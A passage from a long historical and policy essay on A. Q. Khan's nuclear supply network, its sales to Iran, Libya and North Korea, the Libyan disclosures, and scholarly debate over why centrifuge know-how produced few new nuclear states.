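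An order attracted attention only when its specifications showed what it was for. British authorities began to investigate when Pakistan tried to buy electrical equipment whose specifications suited only enrichment centrifuges. The attempt raised suspicion across Western Europe, and some suppliers began to insist on full IAEA supervision before delivery. The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979. It waived the penalties from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

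Trade continued under the stricter rules. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had met Khan when both were students in Delft, was a regular supplier. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of re-exporting an American instrument to Pakistan, but through the 1990s his firms still sent about one shipment of technical goods there a week. Dutch export officials warned him several times not to send particular items, but he ignored the warnings.

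Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978, but engineers at Khan's Kahuta plant kept running into faults that no supplier could fix, and the plant did not reach full operation until 1984.

### From buying to selling

Khan was offering centrifuge technology abroad before Kahuta was fully running. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) reports that he met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, explained what an enrichment programme would require, and offered to sell him centrifuges. The official judged the project too demanding for Libya, and the government declined. Libya at first said its cooperation with Khan began in 1995. Arms Control Today's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya revised its account after members of Khan's network told inspectors that the first contact came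 about a decade earlier.

In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies, which thought he was working only for Pakistan, reportedly could not understand why. His laboratory was also replacing its first model, the P-1, with the faster P-2, so it had used machines and spare parts to dispose of. The surplus made selling easy, but the Libyan meeting suggests that Khan was looking for customers before he had much of it.

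The middlemen who had supplied Pakistan could now supply others. Breivik and Toft note that most of the intermediaries active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for selling nuclear technology to Pakistan. From 1987, scientists at Khan's laboratory also published papers on their centrifuge work that contained details European governments wanted to keep secret. Khan wrote that he meant to "pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy".

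#### Iran

Corera dates the first major deal to 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million in a Dubai hotel room for a set of designs. Iran has shown the IAEA a one-page summary of what it describes as the original offer. The offer covered complete centrifuges, parts, drawings and calculations, as well as equipment for turning uranium into metal and casting it. Casting is a step towards a weapon and isn't needed by a state that wants only reactor fuel, so inspectors asked for a copy of the summary, but Iran refused.

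Iran struggled to buy its own parts using the designs. In 1993 it resumed contact with Khan's associates and agreed to buy machines. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief organiser, told the Malaysian police about one delivery. According to the published police account (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004), Tahir sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and an Iranian brought about $3 million in cash in two briefcases. Corera gives the same sum for the 1987 designs. These may be separate payments or one payment that informants remembered differently.

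The Iranians complained about the quality of the machines, some of which were defective and contaminated with traces of enriched uranium from previous use. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites, although Iran claimed that it had enriched uranium only to low levels. Iran said the particles came from imported equipment, which meant admitting that it had a foreign supplier. Paul Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* says that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in November 2004 that the evidence tended on balance to support this explanation.

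#### North Korea

The exchanges with North Korea are the least documented. Pakistan bought North Korean missiles in the 1990s, when it was short of foreign currency, and Khan's laboratory worked on adapting them. Khan made about 13 trips to North Korea. American officials and several analysts suspected a trade of centrifuge technology for missiles. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999, said that his country had paid for the missiles with money, though he admitted in his 2006 memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone to North Korea.

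An unnamed Pakistani official told reporters that North Korea had ordered P-1 components between 1997 and 2000, and an unnamed American intelligence source said the order was enough for 2,000 machines. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme. Laufer calls the dates of the first transfers highly uncertain. One analyst whom Breivik and Toft cite doubts that Pakistan traded centrifuge technology for missile technology, because by 1997 it already had better missile technology from China. He thinks Pakistan more likely wanted help with extracting plutonium.

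Khan also made offers that failed. Iraq turned him down in 1990 because it feared an American sting, according to documents that inspectors found in 1995.

#### Libya

Libya came back to Khan in 1989 and agreed a deal by January 1991, when it received drawings and some components for the P-1. Its officials felt they had paid too much for what they got. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they saw and received some of this equipment.

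Libya's third attempt began in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 machines and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two machines based on the P-2, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. The order included the pipework, the drive systems, and the equipment for feeding gas in and drawing it off. Breivik and Toft estimate that the intended output was enough weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge has about 100 parts, so Laufer calculates that the order required roughly a million components. The Bush administration valued the whole deal at $100 million.

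Libya also bought a workshop for making centrifuge components so that it could keep the plant running. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. It bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, having first discussed buying 20. American officials believed that this material came from North Korea, because traces on a container matched samples from there. Critics replied that the traces proved only where the container had been. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had described sending uranium by air from Pakistan. By 2008 the IAEA had worked out how the cylinders travelled, but not where the uranium hexafluoride inside them came from.

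### The division of labour

Khan's associates sold Libya a centrifuge plant although they owned no factory that could make one. The IAEA concluded that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries. Its 2008 report lists 13 countries as sources of Libya's components and equipment, including Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

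The designs came from Pakistan, and by the end they were in electronic form. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) describes two compact disks that Libya handed over, one for each centrifuge model, with drawings and instructions for assembly and testing. Finance and shipping ran through Dubai, where Tahir managed a computer company he owned with his brother. He had first met Khan when selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory.

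Investigators who studied the Libyan documents identified at least six workshops in Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Each specialised in different parts, and probably only a few people in each knew what the parts were for. Finished parts went to Dubai, where Tahir's associates repacked them for the customer. The paperwork did not identify the customer.

Khan's associates also arranged for foreign experts to train Libyan staff in power systems, welding, gas handling, quality control and computer-controlled machining, at locations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Libya told the IAEA that none of the courses covered how to assemble or run a centrifuge. If that is accurate, the sellers left out the skills that had taken Pakistan longest to learn, and Libya would have depended on their advice for years.

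Accounts differ on how tightly Khan controlled the trade. Experts quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005) described a centralised "one-stop shop" with technical advice, parts and customer support. Tahir told the police that it was a loose network with no rigid hierarchy and no head. He had an interest in making it look informal, but both descriptions could be true. A customer could order everything from Khan and Tahir, while the suppliers were separate businesses, many of which Khan had known since the 1970s and 1980s. This arrangement would also explain why the trade continued after Musharraf forced Khan into retirement in March 2001. The Malaysian factory that would supply Libya began work after that date.

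Officials in each of these countries saw only a small part of the order. Those in the workshop's country saw a small engineering firm exporting metal parts to Dubai, those in Dubai saw crates arriving from one trading partner and leaving for another, and those in the countries that supplied raw material saw a sale of ordinary metal. Only the customer and a few organisers knew of the whole order. Inspectors in a customer country could have recognised a centrifuge if they had known where to look, but under the safeguards of the time they visited declared sites.

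Intelligence agencies collected information from several countries at once but kept much of it to themselves. Corera describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials after they had penetrated Khan's operation. Some wanted to keep watching to identify every customer, and others wanted to stop him quickly. A single arrest would have warned the rest of the network and left unknown buyers in place, but Libya was placing and enlarging its order while the officials waited.

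### The Malaysian workshop and the BBC China

The best-documented part of the supply chain is a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. It belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of an oil and gas services group. In 2001 Tahir offered SCOPE a contract for what he said were components for the petroleum and gas industry in Dubai. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, the company took on a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a technical consultant. Tinner chose and installed machines and recommended the raw material, which was not on any control list.

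SCOPE staff told the police that Tinner took back his drawings whenever they finished a component, and that he said he was protecting trade secrets. The staff accepted this explanation. SCOPE shipped its products to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Tinner left in October 2003 and reportedly took the hard disk from his computer.

Sources disagree on the contract's price. Laufer, and later Breivik and Toft, put it at $13 million for 25,000 aluminium components. The Inspector General of Police puts it at 13 million Malaysian ringgit. That was about $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time, 3.8 ringgit to the dollar, and the Associated Press reported the same dollar figure. The larger figure almost certainly comes from mistaking ringgit for dollars.

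On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, in the port of Taranto. American and British intelligence had traced its cargo from Malaysia through Dubai. The authorities removed five containers bound for Libya, which held nine kinds of component in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police list totals 25,442 pieces, close to the number in the whole contract, so the seizure probably caught a large share of what SCOPE had made.

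The ship carried no complete machines, although news reports described the cargo as 1,000 centrifuges, or as parts for 1,000. The quantities of each part were uneven, with 2,208 casings but only 400 of one of the smaller fittings, so they don't correspond to an exact number of machines. More importantly, the cargo contained no rotating parts, which do the separation. The IAEA later confirmed that Libya had never received any for its 10,000 machines. If the full order meant a million components, the seized cargo was about 2.5% of it.

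The search also missed a container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on the ship and arrived in Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it. Tahir told the police that a Turkish supplier's equipment for the Libyan workshop had travelled undisturbed on the same ship, and that another consignment had reached Libya two weeks after the seizure. The Inspector General of Police found this unusual and a reason to be sceptical of the operation. A simpler explanation is that the agencies knew about the Malaysian boxes but not the rest.

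Two officers from the CIA and MI6 visited the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, more than a month after the seizure. The police investigated and concluded in February 2004 that SCOPE had broken no law. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the parts and could not say with confidence that they belonged to a centrifuge. They wrote that the parts might have fitted many industrial or household machines, and that only someone who knew of the wider scheme could identify them. This is good evidence that an export inspector could have done little with one crate.

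Malaysia's Inspector General of Police maintained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not control centrifuge components at all, but the supply rule in Article III does cover specially designed equipment. The treaty binds governments, however, and Malaysia had no national law applying the rule to a private company's components. It had also not signed the Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that widens what a state must declare to the IAEA. Political embarrassment may have influenced the tone of the findings, since the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. American officials reportedly doubted that the management knew nothing, but they accepted an assurance that the factory had stopped making such parts.

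### Libya's renunciation and Khan's confession

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Negotiations with the United States and Britain had started before the ship was seized, so the seizure alone did not cause the decision, though Breivik and Toft think it gave the negotiators more leverage. Corera calls the decision a lucky break and says Muammar Gaddafi made it for his own reasons.

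Libya's disclosures helped investigators far more than the cargo did. Libya opened its sites, named its suppliers and handed over its drawings, including weapon plans in bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner. Libya had not enriched any uranium. The IAEA judged that Khan's supply network had been "of decisive importance" to the Libyan programme, which had achieved very little in the decade before it bought from him.

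The United States then pressed Pakistan. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told Musharraf by phone that Washington would go public within weeks and that this was his chance to deal with it. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. He apologised, took full responsibility and said that the government had authorised nothing. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest, which lasted until 2009 according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *A. Q. Khan*.

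### The penalties

By early 2007, governments in eight countries had charged about fifteen people. ElBaradei had said a year earlier that the IAEA had found 30 companies in 30 countries with some involvement, so most of those who took part were never taken to court. Many of them may not have known what they were making. Some of the cases Breivik and Toft report concern the earlier supply of Pakistan.

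| Person | Conduct | Outcome by early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| German businessman (1998) | Exported centrifuge parts to Pakistan | Almost four years in prison |
| German middleman (2005) | Falsified documents about who would use goods sent to Pakistan | Just over seven years in prison, the longest sentence |
| Henk Slebos (2005) | Exported dual-use goods to Pakistan | Four months in prison and a large fine; he appealed |
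| British-based exporter | Illegally exported metallurgical equipment to Pakistan | Suspended sentence and a small fine |
| South African manufacturer (2004) | Suspected of making centrifuge parts for Libya | Released after six days, with all charges dropped |
| Four Japanese executives (2006) | Illegally exported machinery to Malaysia | Pleaded guilty |
| Staff of Khan's laboratory (2004) | Questioned about the transfers | No prosecutions |

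Prosecutors could usually charge people only with breaking national export laws, which often carried small penalties. They also had to prove what a supplier knew about a customer two or three countries away. That evidence was abroad, and governments were slow to share it. Germany asked four countries for judicial help in the trial of one alleged organiser and got no answer. Procedural mistakes then forced the court to start the trial again. Switzerland asked the United States for information about the Tinner family, also without success.

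Intelligence work may have protected some suspects. One of the convicted Germans revealed at the end of his trial that he had been helping Germany's foreign intelligence service track Pakistan's purchases. Observers speculated that the Tinners had a similar arrangement with the CIA, and that the South African manufacturer had traded information for his freedom. Tahir, whose testimony exposed many of the others, spent about a year in Malaysian custody and was believed to be free in Dubai from 2005.

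### What Pakistan's governments knew

Musharraf maintained that Khan had acted alone and for money. He argued that the scientists had needed autonomy and secrecy to build the bomb, and that most of what left the country was knowledge, which no guard could detect. Kerr reported in 2005 that the United States had repeatedly said it had no evidence of government involvement and was satisfied with Pakistan's cooperation. But the Americans needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, so they had a strong reason not to press the question.

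The argument about invisible knowledge does not fit the physical evidence. Khan's customers received assembled machines, and investigators traced large quantities of hardware that moved in and out of Pakistan over many years. Khan had access to cargo aircraft, and customs officers did not inspect his goods. The military guarded his laboratory, and military personnel travelled with him to North Korea. In 1999 the government itself advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges.

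Evidence about individual leaders is strongest for Iran. Two American officials have said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief from 1988 to 1991, spoke to them of sharing nuclear technology with Iran. A Pentagon official remembered Beg threatening to do so if American support proved inadequate. The American ambassador to Pakistan remembered him describing an understanding under which Iran would give oil and conventional weapons in return. Beg has called the Pentagon official's account a lie, but he later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, which he understood to be too outdated to help Iran soon.

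Benazir Bhutto, the prime minister for part of that period, said that she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the army must have known of any. Beg had once refused her access to Khan's laboratory, which supports her claim to have known little. Beg replied that the civilian leaders had controlled Khan. Khan claimed at different times that people close to Bhutto had pressed him to sell to Iran and that army officers had approved the transfers, so his statements do not settle the matter. He also said that two army chiefs knew about the dealings with North Korea, and one of them, Jehangir Karamat, denied it.

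At least some senior officers therefore probably knew of the early transfers to Iran, and it is hard to believe that nobody in the army knew of the flights to North Korea. There is much less evidence that a Pakistani government ordered the sales, and almost none for Libya. The state could also have let Khan profit as a reward for his work on the bomb, without asking what he sold. His quick pardon fits either explanation.

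Khan could have answered many of these questions, but Pakistan did not let foreign investigators interview him. The IAEA had to submit its questions in writing to the Pakistani authorities, who passed back what they said were his answers. Some questions reportedly went unanswered.

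## What recipients achieved, and why few new nuclear states followed

Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all obtained centrifuge designs and parts through Khan's theft or his later sales. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan fuelled its first bomb with uranium from centrifuges. Iran took nineteen years to go from its first drawings to a complete cascade, and Libya never finished one. Cheap, available know-how was clearly not enough on its own, but analysts disagree about what was missing. Some point to skills and institutions that no seller can supply, while others argue that most governments could have mastered the technology but did not want the bomb.

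### What the four recipients built

| State | First designs or parts | Working cascade | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | First enriched uranium in 1978; plant fully running in 1984 | Stolen Urenco designs, parts from European firms | Highly enriched uranium for its first bomb |
| Iran | 1987 | 2006 | Drawings, parts and used machines from Khan's network | Large enrichment industry; no known weapon |
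| Libya | 1991 | None completed | Drawings, assembled machines, parts, a workshop, training and weapon documents from the network | No enriched uranium; gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Probably 1997 to 2000 | Date unknown | Designs and parts from Khan; extent disputed | Nuclear weapons, but its first test used plutonium |

Iran's engineers took about a decade to get a single centrifuge working. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, a study of the country's centrifuges, dates their first successful test to the late 1990s. A diplomatic suspension of enrichment accounts for a little over two of the nineteen years. According to Physics Today, Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, restarted it in January 2006 and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, that April.

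Iran's programme later grew much larger. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* reports that by May 2025 Iran was running 82 cascades at its main plant at Natanz, 46 of them with centrifuges more powerful than its first model. Iran had also learned to make centrifuges itself, and that ability is harder to destroy than a plant. Nearly 4,000 advanced machines were installed but idle at the end of May, and after the strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran Watch noted that some might be salvageable. Inspectors had not monitored centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran had made 10% more machines than it installed at declared sites, it would have had over 1,300 spare advanced ones.

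Libya bought the most complete package but produced the least. It had been trying since the early 1980s, when a foreign expert began helping its technicians, but the IAEA's 2008 report records that they still had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992. Khan's associates delivered 20 assembled machines in 1997, and Libya told inspectors that it had successfully tested one by October 2000. It then began installing three small cascades, but none was complete when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002.

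Some of this failure was due to timing, because the UN embargo had delayed deliveries and the rotating parts for Libya's largest order never arrived. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Libya never put uranium into any machine. It also cited David Albright, who has written a book on the trade, as saying that Khan's network was ready to provide on-site expertise when Libya withdrew. The three years between delivery and the first test are better evidence that Libya lacked skill, because it had complete machines throughout.

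Iraq, which turned Khan down, started a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, the year Iran received its first drawings. The programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers joined it. Iraq then built a modified version of an old Urenco machine and tested it just before the war of January 1991. It had a working machine in under four years, while Iran took about ten. This is only one case, but it suggests that a few experienced people helped more than a set of drawings.

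### Why the designs were hard to use

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses Khan's network to test the idea that the spread of technology leads to the spread of weapons, because it looks like the case most likely to support that idea. A government that gains access to a technology still has to put it into production and fit it into a larger programme, and other states may act against the result. Montgomery argues that Khan's customers ran into trouble at each of these points.

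The drawings were poor. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his copies were incomplete and partly wrong. They also left out why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. This tacit knowledge matters most when something goes wrong, because without it an engineer cannot easily tell which changes are safe. Khan had an interest in playing down what he had sold, but the dates support his claim that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

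The stolen design also created difficulties for Pakistan, which dropped its plans for a simpler machine and had to rework the rest of its enrichment project to suit Khan's. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. Rivalry between Pakistan's plutonium and uranium programmes added to the difficulties. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was badly designed but did not test a new design until 2009.

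North Korea made better choices. It based its programme on the P-2, the better of Pakistan's two models, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Outsiders know little about how much enriched uranium it has produced. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) estimated that by the end of 2011 North Korea could have produced anything from almost no weapons-grade uranium to enough for a dozen or more bombs. Because its 2006 test used plutonium, Khan's help did not significantly speed up its first bomb, though centrifuges have probably added to its stockpile since.

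Montgomery also thinks the network made its customers easier to catch. They all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that had learned to recognise one programme's orders could recognise another's. Knowledge of the machines later helped the saboteurs behind Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. He concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed nuclear proliferation and counts it as a success for those trying to prevent proliferation.

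That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because "slowed" depends on what each state would have done without Khan. Pakistan might well have built its simpler machine sooner. Libya, however, had made no progress in a decade of work with its foreign expert, and the IAEA judged that Khan's network was of decisive importance to its programme. Iran's case is harder to judge, because its enrichment industry grew out of designs it bought and nobody knows how a home-grown effort would have fared. Montgomery's more modest claim is much easier to defend. He counts the Khan sales among at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and no wave of new nuclear states followed.

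### Kemp's argument that nearly every state could do it

Kemp reached the more worrying conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any item on an export list. The machine's requirements have not changed in half a century, while engineering skills and machine tools have improved almost everywhere. By his account, states' abilities overtook those requirements some time in the 1970s and 1980s. A basic machine is enough for a government that wants only a few bombs, and a small plant is hard to find.

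His evidence comes mainly from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview published with the article, he said he had studied 21 programmes and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also worked out what the machine requires and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states built their plants without outside help, and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 countries that used "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The two figures may measure different things, since a country can get foreign help and still use few resources.

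If Kemp is right, export controls on centrifuges cannot stop a determined state, and governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. He does not propose abolishing the controls, which force a state to develop its own machine and spend time correcting faults, make high-performance centrifuges harder to build, and still restrict other routes to a bomb.

Jenkins applied the argument to the negotiations then under way with Iran. If controls are only a hurdle, he asked, did the United States and the European Union really need to insist on a dramatic cut in the number of operating centrifuges? The number matters even if Kemp is right, because a state with thousands of centrifuges can break out faster than one with a few hundred, whether it bought or built them, and so gives other governments less warning.

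Kemp's histories cover countries that developed centrifuges, so they are much weaker evidence of what other countries could do. Italy and Sweden, two of the states that MIT News mentions as having built the machine independently, already had strong industries, and American analysts in 1960 had put Sweden in their most industrial class. To extend his conclusion to "nearly all states", Kemp has to rely on his engineering judgement of what the machine requires. That judgement may be correct, but the real test would be a poor country with few engineers and no foreign help, and few such cases are on record.

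The states that caused most concern also did not work alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges at home and relied on foreign purchases. Matthew Kroenig, who wrote *Exporting the Bomb*, and Albright took a similar view at an event hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The event summary starts from the premise that those who seek nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes on their own.

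States that bought abroad may still have had an alternative, however. Montgomery thinks these governments lacked confidence in their own industry and were drawn to an apparent shortcut. Pakistan's abandoned plan for a simpler machine fits that explanation. This also weakens Kemp's comparison of six years with two, because the states that seek help tend to be those least able to manage without it. Pakistan might have been slower than Sweden whichever design it used.

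A narrower version of Kemp's claim fits the evidence better. Oelrich and Barzashka write in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that even moderately technically advanced nations can build and operate centrifuges. Their claim leaves out the least technically advanced states but covers far more countries than have nuclear weapons.

### Management as the limit

Nuclear programmes have become slower and less successful over time, even though the technology is older and better known. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, discuss the figures in a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. Seven states tried to build the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, three had succeeded by the time of the book, and the average had risen to seventeen years.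 South Africa was fairly quick, while Pakistan and North Korea took much longer. Libya, Iraq, Syria, Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Korea failed, and Iran's outcome was still open.

In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, Hymans (2012) attributes this slowdown to how weapons projects were managed. A weapons project needs scientists and engineers who can make technical decisions, admit mistakes and change course without political interference. States with rule-bound institutions can protect them from an impatient leader. Where officials owe their posts to a ruler's favour, the ruler can disrupt the work even if he funds it generously. Hymans argues that most recent attempts took place in such states.

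Hymans mainly contrasts China with Yugoslavia. Mao Zedong gave the Chinese project high priority, and its gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, had enough freedom to use his staff's skills well. China tested a weapon after about five years. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never did. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) agreed in its review that the cases show good management matters, but noted that Hymans was aiming for a general theory of why nuclear projects succeed or fail, which is far more ambitious.

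Other reviewers in the roundtable had doubts about the theory. Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures. The date that divides the two groups makes these doubts hard to answer, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and supplier states tightened their export rules soon afterwards. Later programmes had to hide from inspectors and buy through middlemen, which would slow even a well-run project. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview with Keck (2012), Hymans acknowledged the effort put into export controls and inspections but still found it striking that so many states struggled with a technology from the 1940s.

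Hymans's list of failures also mixes states that could not finish a weapon with states that may not have wanted to. He counts Brazil as a failure, but Montgomery lists it among the states that pursued a weapon only to a limited extent because they had no clear motive to go further. Both descriptions may be partly true, but the failure of a project that a government only half wanted is weak evidence about how well it was managed.

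Kemp and Hymans agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he accepted that internal institutions seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. He also thought that export controls could make such weaknesses worse. But Kemp expects weak institutions to hold back a small subset of future attempts, while Hymans expects them to hold back most dictatorships in the developing world.

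### Why capable states stopped short

Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons never seriously tried, and neither poor drawings nor poor management explains why. In 1960 Denis Healey, later the British defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that in a secret study of early 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight states that might have the bomb within ten years. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually built one, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

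The four that abstained were at least as industrialised as the four that went ahead, and Sweden, West Germany and Japan all developed centrifuges, so it is reasonable to rule out lack of ability. Something in their circumstances made the bomb less attractive, and for three of the four the obvious candidate is an alliance with the United States.

Security guarantees reduce the benefit of building nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, and it repeated those promises after India's 1974 test on the understanding that the allies would not build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Kemp adds that many countries have strong economic ties with the states that oppose proliferation, and that a government facing no serious threat would risk those ties for little gain.

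The argument about management makes these guarantees more important. Michael Chase of the US Naval War College noted in the roundtable that the states most likely to build a bomb quickly are well-run ones, such as Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection. An ally with good engineers might need only a few years if it feared for its security, while a failed state might struggle for decades even with Khan's drawings.

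A government may want the bomb mainly because it fears that a neighbour will get one first, and a treaty binding both can remove that fear. Nuclear-weapon-free zones apply this approach to whole regions. The earliest covered Latin America and the Caribbean, under a 1967 treaty that all 33 countries there eventually signed. Robichaud thinks the wider norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, controls or threats. The norm's effect is difficult to measure, since the governments that signed treaties most readily were often those with the least interest in a weapon.

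Jenkins counts only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. His count must leave out North Korea, which secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member and later tested a bomb. Even with North Korea added, the number is small for a treaty that almost every state has joined. Jenkins suggests that members see a shared benefit in preserving the treaty and fear what might happen to a latecomer to nuclear weapons.

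That fear has some basis. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud judges that sanctions have a mixed record against the most determined governments but have probably deterred others. Pakistan's government was among the most determined. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to, and American aid cuts did not stop the programme.

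Motives can also change after a state has acquired nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled six warheads in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. Kemp wants governments to work on such motives directly, by reducing the threats states face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. He admits this would take time and require the United States to look seriously at its own arsenal. It would also be hardest in the states that most need it, such as North Korea, because they have few foreign ties to lose.

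### What so few attempts can show

Hymans's record contains seventeen attempts, and the supply of technology, the rules and the political rewards all changed during the same decades. The clearest cases are industrial states such as Italy and Sweden, which built centrifuges but chose not to make weapons. Libya is the clearest opposite case. It wanted a weapon from the mid-1980s until 2003 and spent heavily, but never enriched any uranium.

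Most countries fall into neither group because they have never tried. Nobody knows whether they could succeed, so their restraint is weak evidence for or against Kemp's claim or Hymans's. Ability and motive are also hard to separate. A government that expects its project to fail, or expects other states to discover and punish it, has less reason to start, so some of what looks like political restraint may be an effect of export controls and inspections. A few governments may also have tried in secret and stopped before anyone noticed, so the true number of failures may be higher.

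Slow programmes leave more time for a political solution. Drawing on Hymans, Chase argues that when a project is likely to take many years, other governments need neither attack early nor give in to threats. Libya first met Khan in 1984 and spent nearly twenty years on its attempt, through an embargo, a long estrangement from the West and finally the negotiations in which it gave up the programme. If its engineers had been as quick as Iraq's, it might have had a working plant before those talks began.

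## How supplier states widened their export lists

Export controls may explain some of the delay in Iran and Libya, because neither country could openly buy a centrifuge plant. Two groups of governments write the lists of controlled goods: the Zangger Committee, with 39 members, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Neither group can bind its members, and each government decides on export licences under its own law. Members have lengthened the lists many times since 1974, often after a buyer had found a way round the previous version.

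### How a listed item triggers safeguards

The supply rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, but the treaty does not define the phrase. Fifteen governments that sold nuclear goods or might do so met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition. Some had not yet joined the treaty. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. In a history reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the committee wrote that it had sought rules "on a basis of fair commercial competition". A government that was alone in applying strict rules would have lost orders to governments with looser ones.

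The members agreed on two sets of understandings, one for nuclear material and one for equipment. Each government accepted them in notes to the others and promised to apply them through its own export law. The IAEA published them in September 1974. They have no status in international law, so a member that ignored them would break a promise to the other members but would violate international law only if it also breached the treaty.

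A company can still export listed centrifuge parts to a state outside the treaty, but it has to apply to its own government for a licence. Officials compare the goods with the list. If the goods match, the exporter's government tells the buyer's government that no uranium processed in the plant may go into explosives, and checks that a safeguards agreement with the IAEA will cover that uranium. The buyer's government also has to promise not to pass the parts to another state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards too. The exporter's government can then issue the licence. The document became known as the trigger list because the export "triggers" safeguards.

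The conditions on listed exports applied to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since members without nuclear weapons already had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A buyer had to admit inspectors to the plant that received the goods but could keep them out of its other plants. Pakistan avoided even these conditions, because its agents bought mostly goods that no list covered.

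### The Zangger Committee's revisions, 1974 to 2025

In 1974 the committee covered enrichment with a general entry for equipment especially designed or prepared to separate uranium isotopes. A general entry covers every method, including methods not yet invented. But a customs officer inspecting a metal tube has no description to compare it with, and the seller can claim that the tube has some other purpose. Over the next fifty years the members added descriptions of particular items.

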